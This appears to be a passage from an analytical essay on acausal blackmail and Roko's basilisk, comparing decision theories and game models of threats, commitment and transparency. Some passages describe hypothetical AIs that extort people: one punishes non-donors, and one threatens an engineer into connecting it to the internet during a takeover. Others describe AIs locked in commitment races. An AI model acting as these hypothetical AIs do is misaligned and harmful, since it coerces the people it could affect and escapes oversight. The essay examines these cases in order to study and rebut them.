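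With *k* for the price and *H* for the harm, FDT recommends refusing when *eH* is smaller than *k*, so it has no rule against paying blackmailers. A follower of EDT applies the same test when there is no message, with *b* in place of *e*. The larger the harm relative to the price, the more accurate the blackmailer must be for refusing to make sense. In this example, she may misjudge at most one refuser in a thousand.

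### Policy selection and logical counterfactuals

Two separate ideas produce the refusal, and Soares and Fallenstein explain them one at a time.

Policy selection means choosing a complete map from observations to acts, such as "refuse if a letter comes, otherwise carry on as usual". The agent picks the map that does best over everything that might happen, then takes the act it assigns to the present observation. Among agents who might face Mechanical Blackmail, those with a policy of paying get the letter, while those with a policy of refusing usually don't. An agent that selects policies can always copy an agent that conditions on what it sees, but the reverse is not true. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, though as far as they can tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

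Policy selection alone is not enough if the blackmailer works from an old copy of the agent's code, as in Retro Blackmail, because nothing the agent does now causally affects the copy. The agent also needs logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions about what would be true if an algorithm's output were different. *Functional Decision Theory* explains the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336. If both happen to be pink, though, it is easy to imagine repainting just one. A good prediction is supposed to match the decision in the way the two sums match, whereas a mere correlation is like the shared color.

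Both ideas favor refusing only because the blackmailer's choice depends on a prediction of the victim. Suppose instead that the program starts with probability *q* whatever the victim would do. A policy of paying then has an expected cost of 1,000*q* dollars and a policy of refusing 1,000,000*q* dollars, so FDT recommends paying, as CDT does.

### How far anyone has made this precise

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that doesn't use a graph. It ranks the possible outcomes and, starting with the best, searches through the policies for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that if the agent's algorithm outputs this policy, the environment yields this outcome. It returns the first policy for which it finds such a proof. They apply it to Retro Blackmail, where the best outcome is losing nothing. There is no proof that paying leads to that outcome, but there is one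 that refusing does, because the blackmailer's model of the agent would also refuse. The agent therefore refuses. The same happens in Mechanical Blackmail with a perfect predictor.

This defines a good choice, but nobody could run it as a program, because it needs an oracle to determine which proofs exist. It also handles chance poorly and can go wrong in simple cases. For example, one can prove that an algorithm that always outputs "low" never outputs "medium". In ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, so one can also prove that if the algorithm outputs "medium", the best outcome follows. The search may then select "medium" as the best policy even if "high" would be better. This problem doesn't arise when UDT evaluates its own choice, but Soares and Fallenstein concluded that logical implication may be the wrong account of what would happen. In 2015 they had no satisfactory replacement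 and weren't sure that one exists.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) later gave FDT a cleaner definition in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They paired each variable in a causal graph with a second variable for the mechanism that sets it. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, and FDT picks the rule with the highest expected utility in a model whose arrows include logical as well as causal ones. But they could not say, even in principle, how an agent would learn such a model from observation and experiment. In June 2026, the critical essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* still treated this as the theory's fatal gap. It objects that if someone reasons much as you do but not exactly as you do, it is unclear what fact could settle how their algorithm would have behaved had yours given a different output.

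The lack of a theory of logical counterfactuals matters less for blackmail letters than the essay suggests. MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories by how they treat dependence (evidential, causal or logical) and by whether they condition on what the agent has observed. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the three theories that don't condition on observations, one for each kind of dependence, all take one box. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent following FDT refuses in Mechanical Blackmail for the same reason that she takes one box there. So a version of EDT that chooses a policy without conditioning on the letter should refuse too, and it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues think this version is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. One can therefore argue for refusing without a theory of logical counterfactuals, but one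 still has to justify ignoring the letter.

Still, a few worked problems in which agents refuse fall far short of a general result about which agents can acausally blackmail which others. Bensinger conceded that such a result was missing.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, also raises a difficulty that bears directly on human targets, which is that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor knows only where you come from. The prediction then doesn't depend on the output of your decision procedure, so FDT seems to treat it as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Abram Demski, who works on these theories, suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation, since the case for taking one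 box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes the prediction.

The same reasoning applies to blackmail. If a blackmailer picks victims by profile, the chance of receiving a letter is the same whatever *F*(letter) is, so FDT recommends paying, however accurate the profile is. A future AI that reconstructed people from their donations and old forum posts might well be closer to a profiler than to a perfect simulator. Against such an AI, a policy of refusing has no acausal benefit, and the target's decision again depends on comparing *dH* and *k*, as in CDT.

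MacAskill doubts that any fact settles where modelling ends and profiling begins. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and omits it wherever ours does. The machine runs the same algorithm as ours if the sign means "positive" in that country, and a different one if it means "negative". Whether two processes run the same algorithm therefore depends on how someone interprets the symbols, and MacAskill thinks that choice is arbitrary.

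### Why the critics would pay

Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people respond, though not infallible, and you are certain never to face this situation again. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that of course you should pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this irrelevant because you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

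The test above narrows this example somewhat. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay the dollar only if the blackmailer wrongly picks out fewer than one refuser in a million. But Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer that accurate, so the example still works.

MacAskill's case, Bomb, is an extreme version of the same structure. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note telling you that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again. A policy of taking Right costs $100, while a policy of taking Left kills you with a probability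 of 10⁻²⁴, so FDT recommends Left unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶.

MacAskill takes this to violate a basic constraint he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state the world is in and what each act would yield, she should choose the act that yields the most. The victim in Mechanical Blackmail has this certainty once the program is running. She knows which act would lose her $1,000 and which would lose her $1,000,000.

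The most careful reply, apparently from Demski, appears below MacAskill's essay. A decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it (its "construction"), and we should judge agents by how well they do over the whole construction. Bomb specifies an error rate, which implies that nearly everyone disposed to take Left finds no bomb there. Given those odds, taking Left is the best policy. MacAskill had already objected to this standard with an example about sandwiches. If you expected to prefer avocado but have since found that you prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus, whatever your earlier probabilities were. This objection fails because "choose whichever I turn out to like" is itself a policy, and by the earlier probabilities it beats "always avocado". Policy selection makes full use of evidence about which act is best, and it differs from ordinary updating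 only where the agent's response to the evidence affects what evidence there is.

Another reply, from the LessWrong user dxu, is that the person reading the letter can't assume she is real. She might be the hypothetical victim in the blackmailer's head, and if she refuses, she very likely is. When a reader quoted this to Schwarz, he answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. Schwarz seems to be right unless the blackmailer predicts by running a conscious simulation, in which case his certainty is harder to justify, for the reasons Treutlein gave.

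Defenders of FDT also argue that their agents lose less to blackmailers. Schwarz answers that this depends on what one counts. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better. Over a lifetime, people known to refuse may do better because they receive fewer letters, but that depends on who else is around. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this version, so people who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000 and the others leave with $1,001,000. A reader replied that people reward trustworthiness every day and that vengeful demons are rare. That seems a fair guess about blackmail too, because a blackmailer profits from finding people who pay and normally gains nothing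 by hunting down people who don't. But it is a guess about what our world is like, so it cannot show that refusing is rational in every world.

Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement about the $1 case from neutral premises. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* reports that no academic decision theorist, including Levinstein, adopts FDT. This doesn't refute FDT, but it does mean that refusal isn't the settled view of the field.

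### Deciding to refuse and being someone who refuses

Much of the dispute is about what "rational" applies to. MacAskill proposes applying CDT to anything that can be evaluated, including acts, rules and characters. If other people can tell what sort of person you are, paying may then be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who would refuse.

An agent might get from one to the other by binding itself, that is, by committing irrevocably to a future course of action. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational agents who cannot do this get exploited in some situations. In one of their cases, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, one after another, and she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and is expelled. If she could bind herself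 to stop after some finite number, she could stay.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distils their attitude into the Binding Principle, on which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. This principle would excuse CDT in Mechanical Blackmail, where its followers pay only because they had no chance to bind themselves to refuse. Meacham himself argues that we should reject the principle. He compares it to an older excuse, that a theory's bad results don't count if they arise only for agents who cannot randomise their choices, and finds similar problems in both. Retro Blackmail is a further problem for the principle, because the agent there has a free opportunity to bind itself and CDT recommends declining. A defender would have to answer that the opportunity came too late.

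Schwarz is more sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves, but argues that this doesn't settle what an unbound agent should do. An agent that bound itself earlier carries out its plan like an automaton, without deciding anything at the time, so its behavior is no evidence that someone who is still free to decide should do the same.

A proposal from July 2026 uses this distinction to reconcile the theories. It treats the policy-based theories as theories of commitment, which answer a different question from CDT and EDT. Everyone agrees that it is worth binding yourself beforehand to refuse blackmail if the blackmailer will foresee it. If you make one general commitment now, to act in every situation as you would have wanted to bind yourself to act, you will behave as FDT recommends without having to claim that refusing is rational when it will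 ruin you. This makes the recommendation seem somewhat less paradoxical, but the old difficulty remains, because working out what you would have wanted to commit to requires the same counterfactuals. Whether a person could keep such a commitment in front of a live bomb is a psychological question.

### Accepting trades and refusing threats

A simple policy of accepting trades and refusing threats might sum all this up, and FDT appears to follow it. In a problem that *Functional Decision Theory* takes from Derek Parfit, a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can't enforce payment, but he detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If she is someone who pays, her expected loss is $10,990, and if she isn't, it is $990,000. So FDT recommends paying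 the driver once she is in the city, though it recommends refusing an equally accurate blackmailer who demands $1,000 before any harm is done.

However, FDT follows the simple policy only when the blackmailer is accurate enough. If she were 99 percent accurate and could do $1,000,000 of damage, she would wrongly select one refuser in a hundred. Refusing would then cost $10,000 on average, and FDT would recommend paying her as well.

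The policy also needs a way to tell threats from trades. In both, one agent's action depends on whether the other complies. The proposal is a threat if refusing leaves the other agent worse off than some baseline, and a trade if refusing leaves her at the baseline and complying leaves her better off. As the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov has pointed out, the distinction then depends on the choice of baseline. For the hitchhiker, the baseline is plausibly what would have happened had the driver never come by, but in other cases it is less clear.

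Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. The human has heard that UDT predicts well, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Whether the agent has accepted a trade or given in to a threat depends on the baseline, because it gains a dollar compared with getting nothing but loses four compared with an even split. The example also shows that a policy-based agent can do badly against an opponent who won't yield, a weakness that blackmailers exploit when they commit to ignoring refusals.

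Whether Roko's AI makes a threat or offers a trade can depend on the baseline used for comparison. An AI that tortured people who had not donated would be making a threat by almost any standard. But an AI that built a paradise and admitted only donors would be offering a trade if the baseline is a world with no such AI, and making a threat if the baseline is how a benevolent AI would have treated everyone. Using the other agent's normal behavior as the baseline doesn't help much either. By that standard, an arsonist who loves fires is trading when he offers to spare your house for a fee, so blackmailers would have a reason to learn to enjoy arson.

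FDT's formula avoids the labels, because the agent only has to know how the other side's behavior would change if *F*(*x*) changed. If a prediction that she will comply leads to the harm, that favors refusing, and if it leads to a rescue, that favors complying. But nobody has given a satisfactory formal account of this kind of dependence, so "Refuse all threats" is a sensible rule of thumb in clear cases rather than a proven result of the theory.

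### Threats in force and threats that someone infers

Suppose the critics are right that rationality requires giving in once a threat is in force and giving in is less bad than the threatened harm. That would be a norm of the kind Bensinger asked about, but it would cover far less than acausal blackmail.

In the cases that support Guaranteed Payoffs, the agent receives a blackmailer's demand or sees a bomb with a note beside it. The principle applies only to agents who are certain of their situation, but MacAskill suggests that similar principles could cover agents who are nearly certain. Alice might qualify, since she has read Bob's program. If the program will punish her for refusing, the critics' norm favors paying. Under a policy-based theory, she would first have to consider whether the program threatens her because someone predicted that she would give in.

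People who have merely heard of the basilisk have no letter and no program. They infer the threat from the thought that the AI would gain by making it, and the AI would gain only if they complied. Suppose a blackmailer threatens exactly those targets it correctly predicts will pay. If the target is going to pay, there is a threat, and paying *k* is better than suffering *H*. If she is going to refuse, there is no threat, and she loses nothing by refusing. Both situations are consistent, and she follows the critics' norm in both, so the norm doesn't require her to end up in the one where she loses *k*. She can't treat the threat as a fixed fact when deciding whether to pay, because her only reason to believe in it is an assumption about what she will decide.

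The dispute over ignoring one's evidence also matters little here. As MacDermott and colleagues note, it makes a difference only when an agent can condition her choice on something she observes, but here nobody has sent her anything to observe.

The critics could extend the norm to her only with evidence of the threat that does not presuppose her compliance. She might have reason to believe that the blackmailer will punish refusers regardless, or that it threatens everybody because a few people pay. Either belief would make the threat independent of her choice, and if she were certain of it, FDT would recommend paying, as the critics do. But she would be guessing about the character of an agent that may never exist, and Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply to guesses. She would have to weigh the harm by its probability, and no theory of how to choose between paying and refusing provides that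 probability.

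## Game models of threats between agents that predict each other

It is an equilibrium for one agent to threaten and the other to pay. It is also an equilibrium for the first to make no threat because the second would refuse, and nothing said so far determines which of the two occurs. Game theorists have studied what happens when one side can commit first, when both sides try to, and when each can read the other's program. Bensinger and V_V disagreed about all three cases in 2015.

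### A threat with numbers

Tobias Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two people who own $10,000 each. One has a button that would destroy all of the other's money and $500 of his own. He threatens to press it unless she sends him $1,000. In units of $100, the demand is worth 10, and the punishment costs the target 100 and the blackmailer 5.

Suppose that the blackmailer can bind himself to punish a refusal, and that the target will see whether he has done so. He decides whether to bind himself, and she decides how she would respond to a threat. The table gives his gain or loss first and hers second:

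| | Target would pay | Target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer commits to punishing refusal | 10, −10 | −5, −100 |
| Blackmailer makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria. In the first, he commits to the threat and she would pay. He would give up 10 by not threatening her, and she would lose another 90 by refusing. In the second, he makes no threat and she would refuse if threatened. He would lose 5 by threatening her, and she can't improve on 0. Both players are responding rationally to each other in either equilibrium, so rationality of this kind doesn't determine which one occurs. Common interest doesn't either, since he prefers the first and she prefers the second.

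In this table, refusing never does better than paying and sometimes does 90 worse. That result depends on her seeing his commitment before she acts. If she can visibly bind herself to refuse before he decides, he has to choose between losing 5 and losing nothing, so he leaves her alone.

If nobody can commit, the threat fails for the reason Ellsberg described, since the target can expect the blackmailer not to carry it out. Game theorists call this an incredible threat. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer point out in *Commitment and Extortion* (2007) that the threat becomes credible if the blackmailer commits to it before the target acts.

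According to *The Blackmail Equation*, once the blackmailer can commit, it doesn't matter how much he would lose by punishing, because he never has to do it. The Baron could promise to reveal the affair and also burn down his own palace, and the Countess would still hand over the money. This holds if every target pays, but not if only a fraction *f* of a population would pay and the blackmailer has to threaten everyone. If he gains 10 from each target who pays and loses 5 by punishing each one who doesn't, he expects 10*f* − 5(1 − *f*) per target, which is positive only if *f* is above one third. If he lost 500 by punishing, as he might by burning down a palace, more than 98 percent of targets would have to pay for him to profit.

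Targets can therefore give in occasionally without making threats profitable. If each of them gave in 30 percent of the time, the blackmailer would lose half a unit per threat on average. If the rate is above one third, everyone gets a threat, and those who refuse lose 100 each while those who give in lose 10. Refusing protects an individual only if the blackmailer can tell her apart from the people who would give in, or if enough others refuse too.

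Baumann gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well. The blackmailer must have a lot to gain compared with what he risks (10 against 5 in this example). The target must have little to gain by refusing compared with what she risks (10 against 90). The punishment must also hurt her much more than it hurts him (20 times more). These numbers favor the blackmailer, but he still needs a way to commit to his threat.

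### Who commits first

The strongest objection in the discussion below *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* was V_V's reply to the idea that a target can bind herself to ignore threats. V_V wrote that people cannot reliably precommit, and that where both sides can, the one who does so first generally wins. If Bob has already committed to ignoring Alice's commitments, she has no incentive to commit to ignoring his threats. If both reason acausally, even being born first doesn't help Alice, because she can predict that Bob will have an incentive to threaten her and disregard her commitment. She therefore has an incentive not to make one.

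V_V is largely right about people. The philosopher Pruss (2015) considered an agent who follows CDT and adopts a policy of refusing blackmailers. The agent can still drop the policy once the blackmail arrives, and would then do better by dropping it. Pruss then tried a model in which making a commitment changes the agent's utilities. In the game above, a promise to refuse would hold only if breaking it felt worse to the target than losing 90. The blackmailer's promise to punish would hold if backing down felt worse to him than losing 5, so he could commit much more easily.

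A player who can commit only partly may do worse than one who can't commit at all. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) concerns games in which a leader can rule out some of her actions before the other player moves, but can't narrow them down to one. She may end up with less than the worst she could expect if both players moved at once.

However, a target who can't bind herself to refuse still has to decide whether to comply when the time comes. V_V's point removes one of her defenses but gives her no reason to comply. V_V also said, correctly, that agents don't need precommitment to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and a target who follows FDT doesn't need it to refuse blackmail either.

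As for who wins when both sides can commit, Harrenstein and colleagues give a procedure for finding the best commitment for whoever goes first. It has three steps:

1. The player picks the outcome they like best.
2. For every other action the second player might take, the first player commits to the response that hurts the second player most.
3. If the second player would still rather deviate, the first player moves on to their next-best outcome and tries again.

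In the threat game, this procedure gives the blackmailer his 10 if he commits first. If the target commits first, she commits to refusing, the response that hurts him most, and he doesn't threaten her because he prefers 0 to −5, which gives her her favorite outcome. The procedure therefore produces either equilibrium, depending only on who commits first. V_V's rule holds in this game, though Harrenstein and colleagues found that committing earlier isn't an advantage in every game.

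Each side can try to preempt the other's commitment. Bob commits to punishing refusers, Alice commits to refusing no matter what he has committed to, Bob commits to punishing refusers no matter what they have committed to, and so on. This regress has no last step, but neither side gains by continuing it, because "refuse, no matter what" and "punish refusers, no matter what" already cover every later move by the other side. If both adopt these policies, Bob loses 5 and Alice loses 100. Harrenstein and colleagues avoid the regress by stipulating that players commit in a fixed order and cannot make a commitment conditional on an earlier one.

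V_V's objection fails at the last step, where V_V tries to end the regress in Bob's favor. Bob loses 5 for each person he punishes who bound themselves before he existed, and he gains nothing from them. The policy can benefit him overall only if other people who would have bound themselves foresee it and decide not to. V_V therefore assumes that Alice adapts to Bob's policy while he doesn't adapt to hers. One can just as well assume the reverse. Bob then predicts that Alice will have an incentive to refuse regardless of what he does, so he has an incentive not to adopt the policy. V_V's argument shows that Alice gets no automatic advantage from living earlier if both reason acausally. But it doesn't give Bob an advantage either, and he needs one to force Alice to pay.

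The order in which agents commit might break the tie in the target's favor. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) analyzes a game in which one player can nullify a threat by committing before the others. If that player commits last, the others have already fixed their behavior, and the player knows that any threat made then will have to be carried out. A blackmailer is in the same position when the target has already decided to refuse.

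An advanced AI might also predict people very well while remaining opaque to them. Baumann reports an argument that this helps the people, because the AI can verify their commitments but they can't verify the AI's, so only their commitments can influence the other side. He considers it an open question whom better prediction helps in general.

### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the same contest in general terms. He uses "consequentialist" for an agent that looks only at the consequences of the options in front of it and ignores how those options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, each wants to commit first. The standard illustration is Chicken,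 in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out their steering wheel wins.

"First" here refers to how early in its own reasoning an agent commits, not to clock time. As an agent works out what others would do, what it learns about their commitments constrains its later choices. To win, it has to commit before it has learned much, and therefore before it has thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. They meet many years later and end up in an all-out war that neither wanted. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was big, but thought it might matter even more than giving AIs the right values.

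In a commitment race, a person who carefully works out what a future AI would commit to is like the driver in a game of Chicken who sees the other driver throw out the steering wheel. In an angry comment under Roko's post, Yudkowsky told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. Commitment races are a reason for that advice, at least for readers who can think in that much detail.

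DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that an agent isn't guaranteed to solve the problem by adopting a policy of refusing unfair demands. The policy works if nearly everyone else adopts it too, or if the other agent chooses its own policy in response. But the other agent may have deliberately avoided responding in this way so that it couldn't be exploited, just as the refusing agent did.

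In the threat game, suppose that a fraction *u* of blackmailers punish every refuser, whatever they predict, and the rest threaten only targets they expect to pay. A target who would pay loses 10 to either kind. One who would refuse loses 100*u* on average, so refusing is better for her only if *u* is below 10 percent. A blackmailer does better by punishing every refuser than by making no threats if he expects more than a third of targets to pay. Suppose she believes that *u* is 5 percent and he believes that half of all targets pay. Then she refuses and he punishes her, so she loses 100 and he loses 5, even though both chose sensibly given their beliefs. DiGiovanni calls such choices optimal *ex ante*, meaning on the information available beforehand, although everyone regrets them *ex post*.

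Policy-based theories don't remove the problem. An agent that follows one may ignore information that would weaken its bargaining position, such as the fact that the other side has already made a demand. If both agents do this, DiGiovanni says, they are basically playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. It doesn't help much if both aim to follow the same theory, because they may still model the situation differently or start from different expectations about whom they will meet. One agent's choice then doesn't necessarily determine the other's. This also counts against Roko's argument, because an AI can hardly influence a person acausally if the two decide in unrelated ways.

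DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only to the arguments that make this look certain. One of those arguments was weakened soon after it was published, which supports this caution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally claimed that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until it has committed. Four days later its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and made a weaker claim instead, that when both sides have raced, the proposed solution would keep a slight overlap in their demands from escalating into disaster.

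These models show that refusing isn't always best, but they don't show that a reasoning norm can force acausal blackmail on agents. Giving in is better than refusing if blackmailers who punish regardless are common enough, but not if they are rare. Nobody can work out how common they are by reasoning about rationality alone.

### Being believed and then not punishing

So far, the target has been able to see whether the blackmailer has committed. In acausal blackmail, she has to pay or refuse without any such signal, and he keeps the money whether or not he would have punished her. This changes one cell of the table:

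| | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer punishes refusers | 10, −10 | −5, −100 |
| Blackmailer punishes nobody | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Punishing refusers now never does better than punishing nobody, and it does worse if the target refuses. The objection that earlier applied to refusing now applies to punishing. There are still two equilibria. In the one where the target pays, the blackmailer could give up his policy of punishing refusers without losing anything. In the other, where the target refuses and the blackmailer punishes nobody, either player would do worse by switching alone.

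The lower left cell contains Bensinger's bluffing argument. A blackmailer does best if the target gives in out of fear and the blackmailer uses no resources on punishment. Since people can work this out, they should expect the threat to be empty. One commenter saw a contradiction, because an AI clever enough to fool people about its intentions should also be able to hide that it is bluffing. Bensinger answered that the AI could do so only once it existed, because it has no control over the crude mental model that somebody has of it today.

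V_V's more serious objection was that an AI that collects the money and skips the punishment behaves like someone who gets the million and then takes both boxes. V_V had assumed that the AI takes one box, so Bensinger seemed to have contradicted that premise.

One can test this by calculating when a policy-based AI does better by punishing than by bluffing. Let *p* be the chance that the target pays if the AI's real policy is to punish refusers, and *p*₀ the chance that she pays if its real policy is to bluff. The punishing policy earns 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) and the bluffing policy earns 10*p*₀, so punishing is better only if *p* is above (1 + 2*p*₀)/3.

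Alice, who reads the program, pays if the threat is real and refuses if it isn't. For her, *p* is 1 and *p*₀ is 0, so the AI does better with a real threat than with a bluff. If a bluff would get money out of half of all targets, a real threat would have to work on more than two thirds of them to do better. If targets can't tell a real threat from a bluff, *p* equals *p*₀. The condition then requires *p* to be above 1, which is impossible, so the AI never punishes anyone.

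The same AI can therefore take one box when an accurate predictor has filled them and bluff people who cannot predict it. Even in Newcomb's problem, with the usual sums, a committed one-boxer takes both boxes if the predictor does no better than a coin toss. V_V's charge succeeds only for Alice. Bensinger similarly replied that Newcomb's problem stipulates that nobody can trick the predictor, whereas such reliable mutual understanding is hard to engineer in the real world, and fully credible acausal blackmail would be at least as hard.

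### What the target has to know

The gap between *p* and *p*₀ measures how closely the target's beliefs follow the AI's real policy. In this game, with *p*₀ at zero, the gap has to be more than a third. Yudkowsky made the same point without numbers in 2014. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player would most like to defect while the other trusts them and cooperates. A player needs very strong knowledge of the other to rule this out. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs with such knowledge of each other might manage to cooperate if they badly wanted to, but that no human yet had such knowledge. He also asked why anyone would go to that much trouble to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out the threat.

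V_V might answer that the target doesn't need the details, because it is enough to know that the AI will be powerful and utilitarian and take one box, and that such an AI will punish. But this reasoning leads her to the same belief whether the AI that eventually exists punishes people or bluffs. So *p* equals *p*₀, and an AI of exactly the type V_V described would have no reason to punish. For it to have a reason, the target would have to know something that she could not have come to believe if the AI were a bluffer.

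Programs can sometimes have such knowledge. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a program called FairBot that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots provably cooperate, even if their code differs, rather than waiting for each other forever as one might expect. According to the survey, programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. The basilisk's target is a human, and to gain such knowledge she would have to read a program that nobody has written yet.

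Baumann notes a related problem for blackmailers who can act only in the distant future. Ordinary extortionists can demonstrate commitment by carrying out a small part of the threat. Someone whose threat takes effect long after the conflict is over can't do this, and an AI that doesn't yet exist can't demonstrate anything.

### Reasons to punish blackmail

Bensinger's point about punishing blackmail was that other agents, both humans and AIs, gain from discouraging it, and the AI has to take their reactions into account whatever its own values are. V_V thought Bensinger meant that the AI would have a built-in rule against blackmail, which would contradict the premise that it is a utilitarian.

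Baumann adds retaliation to his example by giving the target a second button, which destroys $2,000 of the blackmailer's money and $1,000 of her own. If she is certain to press it after being punished, punishing her costs the blackmailer 25 units instead of 5, and costs her 110. His gain if she pays is unchanged, so in the population version, threats become profitable only if more than 71 percent of targets pay, up from a third.

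People living before the AI can retaliate by not building it. One commenter in the 2015 thread proposed going further and building a hostile rival out of spite unless the AI went far out of its way to please him. But a counterthreat needs credibility as much as a threat does, although Baumann suspects that people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. Retaliation is a good defense for society but a weak one for an individual target. One person has little influence over which AIs get built, and because measures against extortion are a public good, each person would rather leave the work to others.

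A policy-based blackmailer may have reasons not to make threats. Baumann points out that if its decisions are correlated with those of similar agents, then extorting someone makes it more likely that others will extort it. Also, if several blackmailers threaten the same person with ever larger punishments, she can't satisfy them all, and a general policy of refusing becomes more attractive to her.

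Not all of Baumann's conclusions favor the target. In one of his scenarios, an AI tells an engineer to connect it to the internet, or it will kill him once it has taken over by other means. Baumann doubts that the AI could credibly commit to this, since killing the engineer would gain it nothing by then. Still, his hunch is that most unprepared humans would give in, partly because a superintelligence would find unforeseen ways to persuade them. An acausal blackmailer could not use such persuasion, because it cannot talk to its target.

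### Programs that read each other

Recent formal work mostly studies cooperation, but some of it applies directly to threats. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyze games in which each player submits a program that reads the opponent's program before acting. This makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, a program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself, or only when it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. If both players submit the same program of either kind, neither gains by switching to another.

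They also prove that letting players read each other's code doesn't remove any of the original game's pure equilibria. If two actions form an equilibrium in the original game, then two programs that always take those actions, whatever code they read, form an equilibrium among programs. In the first threat game, it therefore remains an equilibrium for the blackmailer always to threaten and the target always to pay, and another for the blackmailer never to threaten and the target always to refuse, even when the players are completely transparent to each other. Baumann had reached a similar conclusion informally. With visible source code, he found it just as plausible that the target's refusal deters the threat as that the blackmailer's verifiable commitment makes the target give in.

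Being able to simulate the blackmailer can hurt the target. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) let one player give up a little payoff to learn what the other will do, and assume that this player then always makes the best response. If the target simulates, she sees the blackmailer's commitment to his threat and pays, so her ability to simulate gives him a reason to commit. If the blackmailer simulates instead, he sees that the target will refuse and has no reason to punish her. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarizes the findings on simulation by saying that it can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also lower welfare by making new threats possible. For the same reason, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use"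 and warns that it could enable extortion in AI systems.

The assumption of best responses rules out agents that punish even though doing so no longer helps them, and acausal blackmail requires such an agent. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits their results. Harrenstein and colleagues assume the opposite, that commitments are absolutely binding and cover every foreseeable circumstance. If commitments can break, the blackmailer again has no reason to carry out his threat, unless he has some further motive.

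Full transparency is also a strong assumption, and Duclaux and colleagues relax it. In their more general model, a program receives only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be running. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. With no transparency, the program receives the same distribution whatever its opponent is, so the players are effectively playing the original game. A person thinking about an AI that nobody has built is in this position. Her original game is the one in the second table, where the blackmailer never gains anything by punishing refusers.

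Agents may also not reach an equilibrium. In a later review of his own post, DiGiovanni called equilibrium a misleading and ill-motivated way to think about game theory, especially acausal trade. Outside equilibrium, a blackmailer who never backs down may meet a target who never pays. That makes refusing riskier, but rationality still doesn't require paying, because the size of the risk depends on how common such blackmailers are.

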